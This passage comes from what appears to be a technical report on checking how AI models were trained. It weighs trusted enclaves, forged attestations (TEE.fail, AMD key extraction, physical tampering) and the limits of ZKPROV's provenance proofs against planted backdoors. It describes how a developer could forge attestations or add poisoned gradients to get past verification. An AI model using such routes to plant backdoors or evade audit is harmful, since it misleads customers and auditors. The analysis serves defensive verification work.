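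An enclave's measurement covers the software, so the training program would have to hash its data and results. The enclave could then sign a statement that the measured program had produced weights with a given hash from a corpus with a given hash. Allen and colleagues group enclaves and cryptographic proofs as "trusted computers", because both can certify that an output came from running a program on an input. Enclaves therefore leave open the same questions about the data, program and seed as an ordinary proof of training does.

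The main advantage of enclaves is speed. Nvidia reports that inference runs at up to 98% of its normal speed with the protection switched on. This makes it practical for a provider to have an enclave sign every answer, which would show customers that the answer came from the committed weights. An enclave could also run a classifier over a secret corpus and sign the result, probably with far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof would need.

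Training may slow down more than inference, because the chips exchange gradients at every step and the hardware has to encrypt them. Nvidia describes protection for groups of up to eight chips. A run on 16,384 chips would have to combine 2,048 such groups, and one group with a forged attestation could add poisoned gradients to the total.

Forging an attestation has become cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device they built for less than \$1,000 to record all traffic between a server's processor and its memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The processor encrypts this traffic, but predictably enough that the researchers could work out secret keys, including signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, some of them fully updated. An attacker with such keys can run an unprotected program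 on an Nvidia chip and still pass attestation. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor derives its signing keys from this secret, so an attacker who has it can impersonate a secure machine.

Physical attacks are a particular problem here because the developer may own the servers. A developer that wanted to plant a backdoor could open a server in its own data centre and take as long as it needed to tamper with the hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses enclaves to certify properties of large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats it defends against. Protecting the graphics chip separately doesn't solve this, because its security depends on the processor's, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap,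 and Bridge* (2025) explains.

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip manufacturers and everybody with access to the machines. Trusting the people with access would be more reasonable if an independent company ran the data centre or inspectors sealed the servers. Trusting the manufacturers is harder to avoid. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

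### Proving where the data came from

Another approach tries to link a model to an approved dataset without proving any training steps. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, use the example of a hospital that signs a description of its patient records, including their hash. A company fine-tunes a model on the records and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof establishes four things:

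- The hospital signed the dataset's description.
- The committed weight changes are the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model.
- The company correctly multiplied those changes by numbers derived from its commitments to the description and signature, and added up the results.
- A published hash combines the commitment to the description with the customer's question and the model's answer.

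Suppose the base model has the weights (2, 5) and the fine-tuned model has (3, 1). The changes are (1, −4). If the derived numbers are (3, 2), the sum is $3 \times 1 + 2 \times (-4) = -5$. The company can prove all of this whether it got the weights (3, 1) by training on the hospital's records, training on poisoned text or making them up. The proof doesn't show that fine-tuning the base model on the signed dataset produces the new weights, which is the only relation that would distinguish these cases.

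The proof also doesn't show that the model produced the answer, because anyone can hash a question together with an answer they wrote themselves. And it takes the base model as given, so a backdoor from pretraining would remain.

Namazi and colleagues say the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Their soundness theorem doesn't support this, because it counts a proof as forged only if it contains a signature that the hospital never issued. A company with a genuine signature could ignore the dataset, and its proof still wouldn't count as forged.

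ZKPROV's proof is fast because it omits the training steps. For a model with 32 layers, it takes 1.45 seconds on a laptop in the main benchmark, though a later comparison in the paper lists 122 seconds. On its own, ZKPROV requires customers to trust the company about the training and the hospital about the data. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining it with proofs of training and inference. An auditor could then examine a corpus and sign its hash, and the developer could prove that it had trained on exactly that corpus.

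### The substitutes and the five premises

The table assumes the developer supplies the data, the program and the seed. "Can examine" means somebody can look for planted behaviour but may not find it.

| Substitute | Clean data | Harmless program | Seed nobody chose | Correct steps | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor repeats the run | Auditor can examine | Auditor can examine | No | Yes, if the auditor is honest | Yes, if published |
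| Refereed training | Trainers can examine | Trainers can examine | No | Yes, if one trainer is honest | Yes, if published |
| Open release without exact replay | Anyone can examine | Anyone can examine | No | Only within a tolerance | Yes |
| Open release with exact replay (OPEN-1B) | Anyone can examine | Anyone can examine | No | Yes, for the steps that somebody replays | Yes |
| Recomputing the last layers | Auditor can examine | Auditor can examine | No | Last layers only | Yes, if published |
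| Attested hardware | Fixes the data and can run a classifier | Fixes the program | No | Yes, if nobody has extracted a key | Yes, if an enclave signs the answers |
| ZKPROV | Shows who signed a dataset | No | No | No | No |
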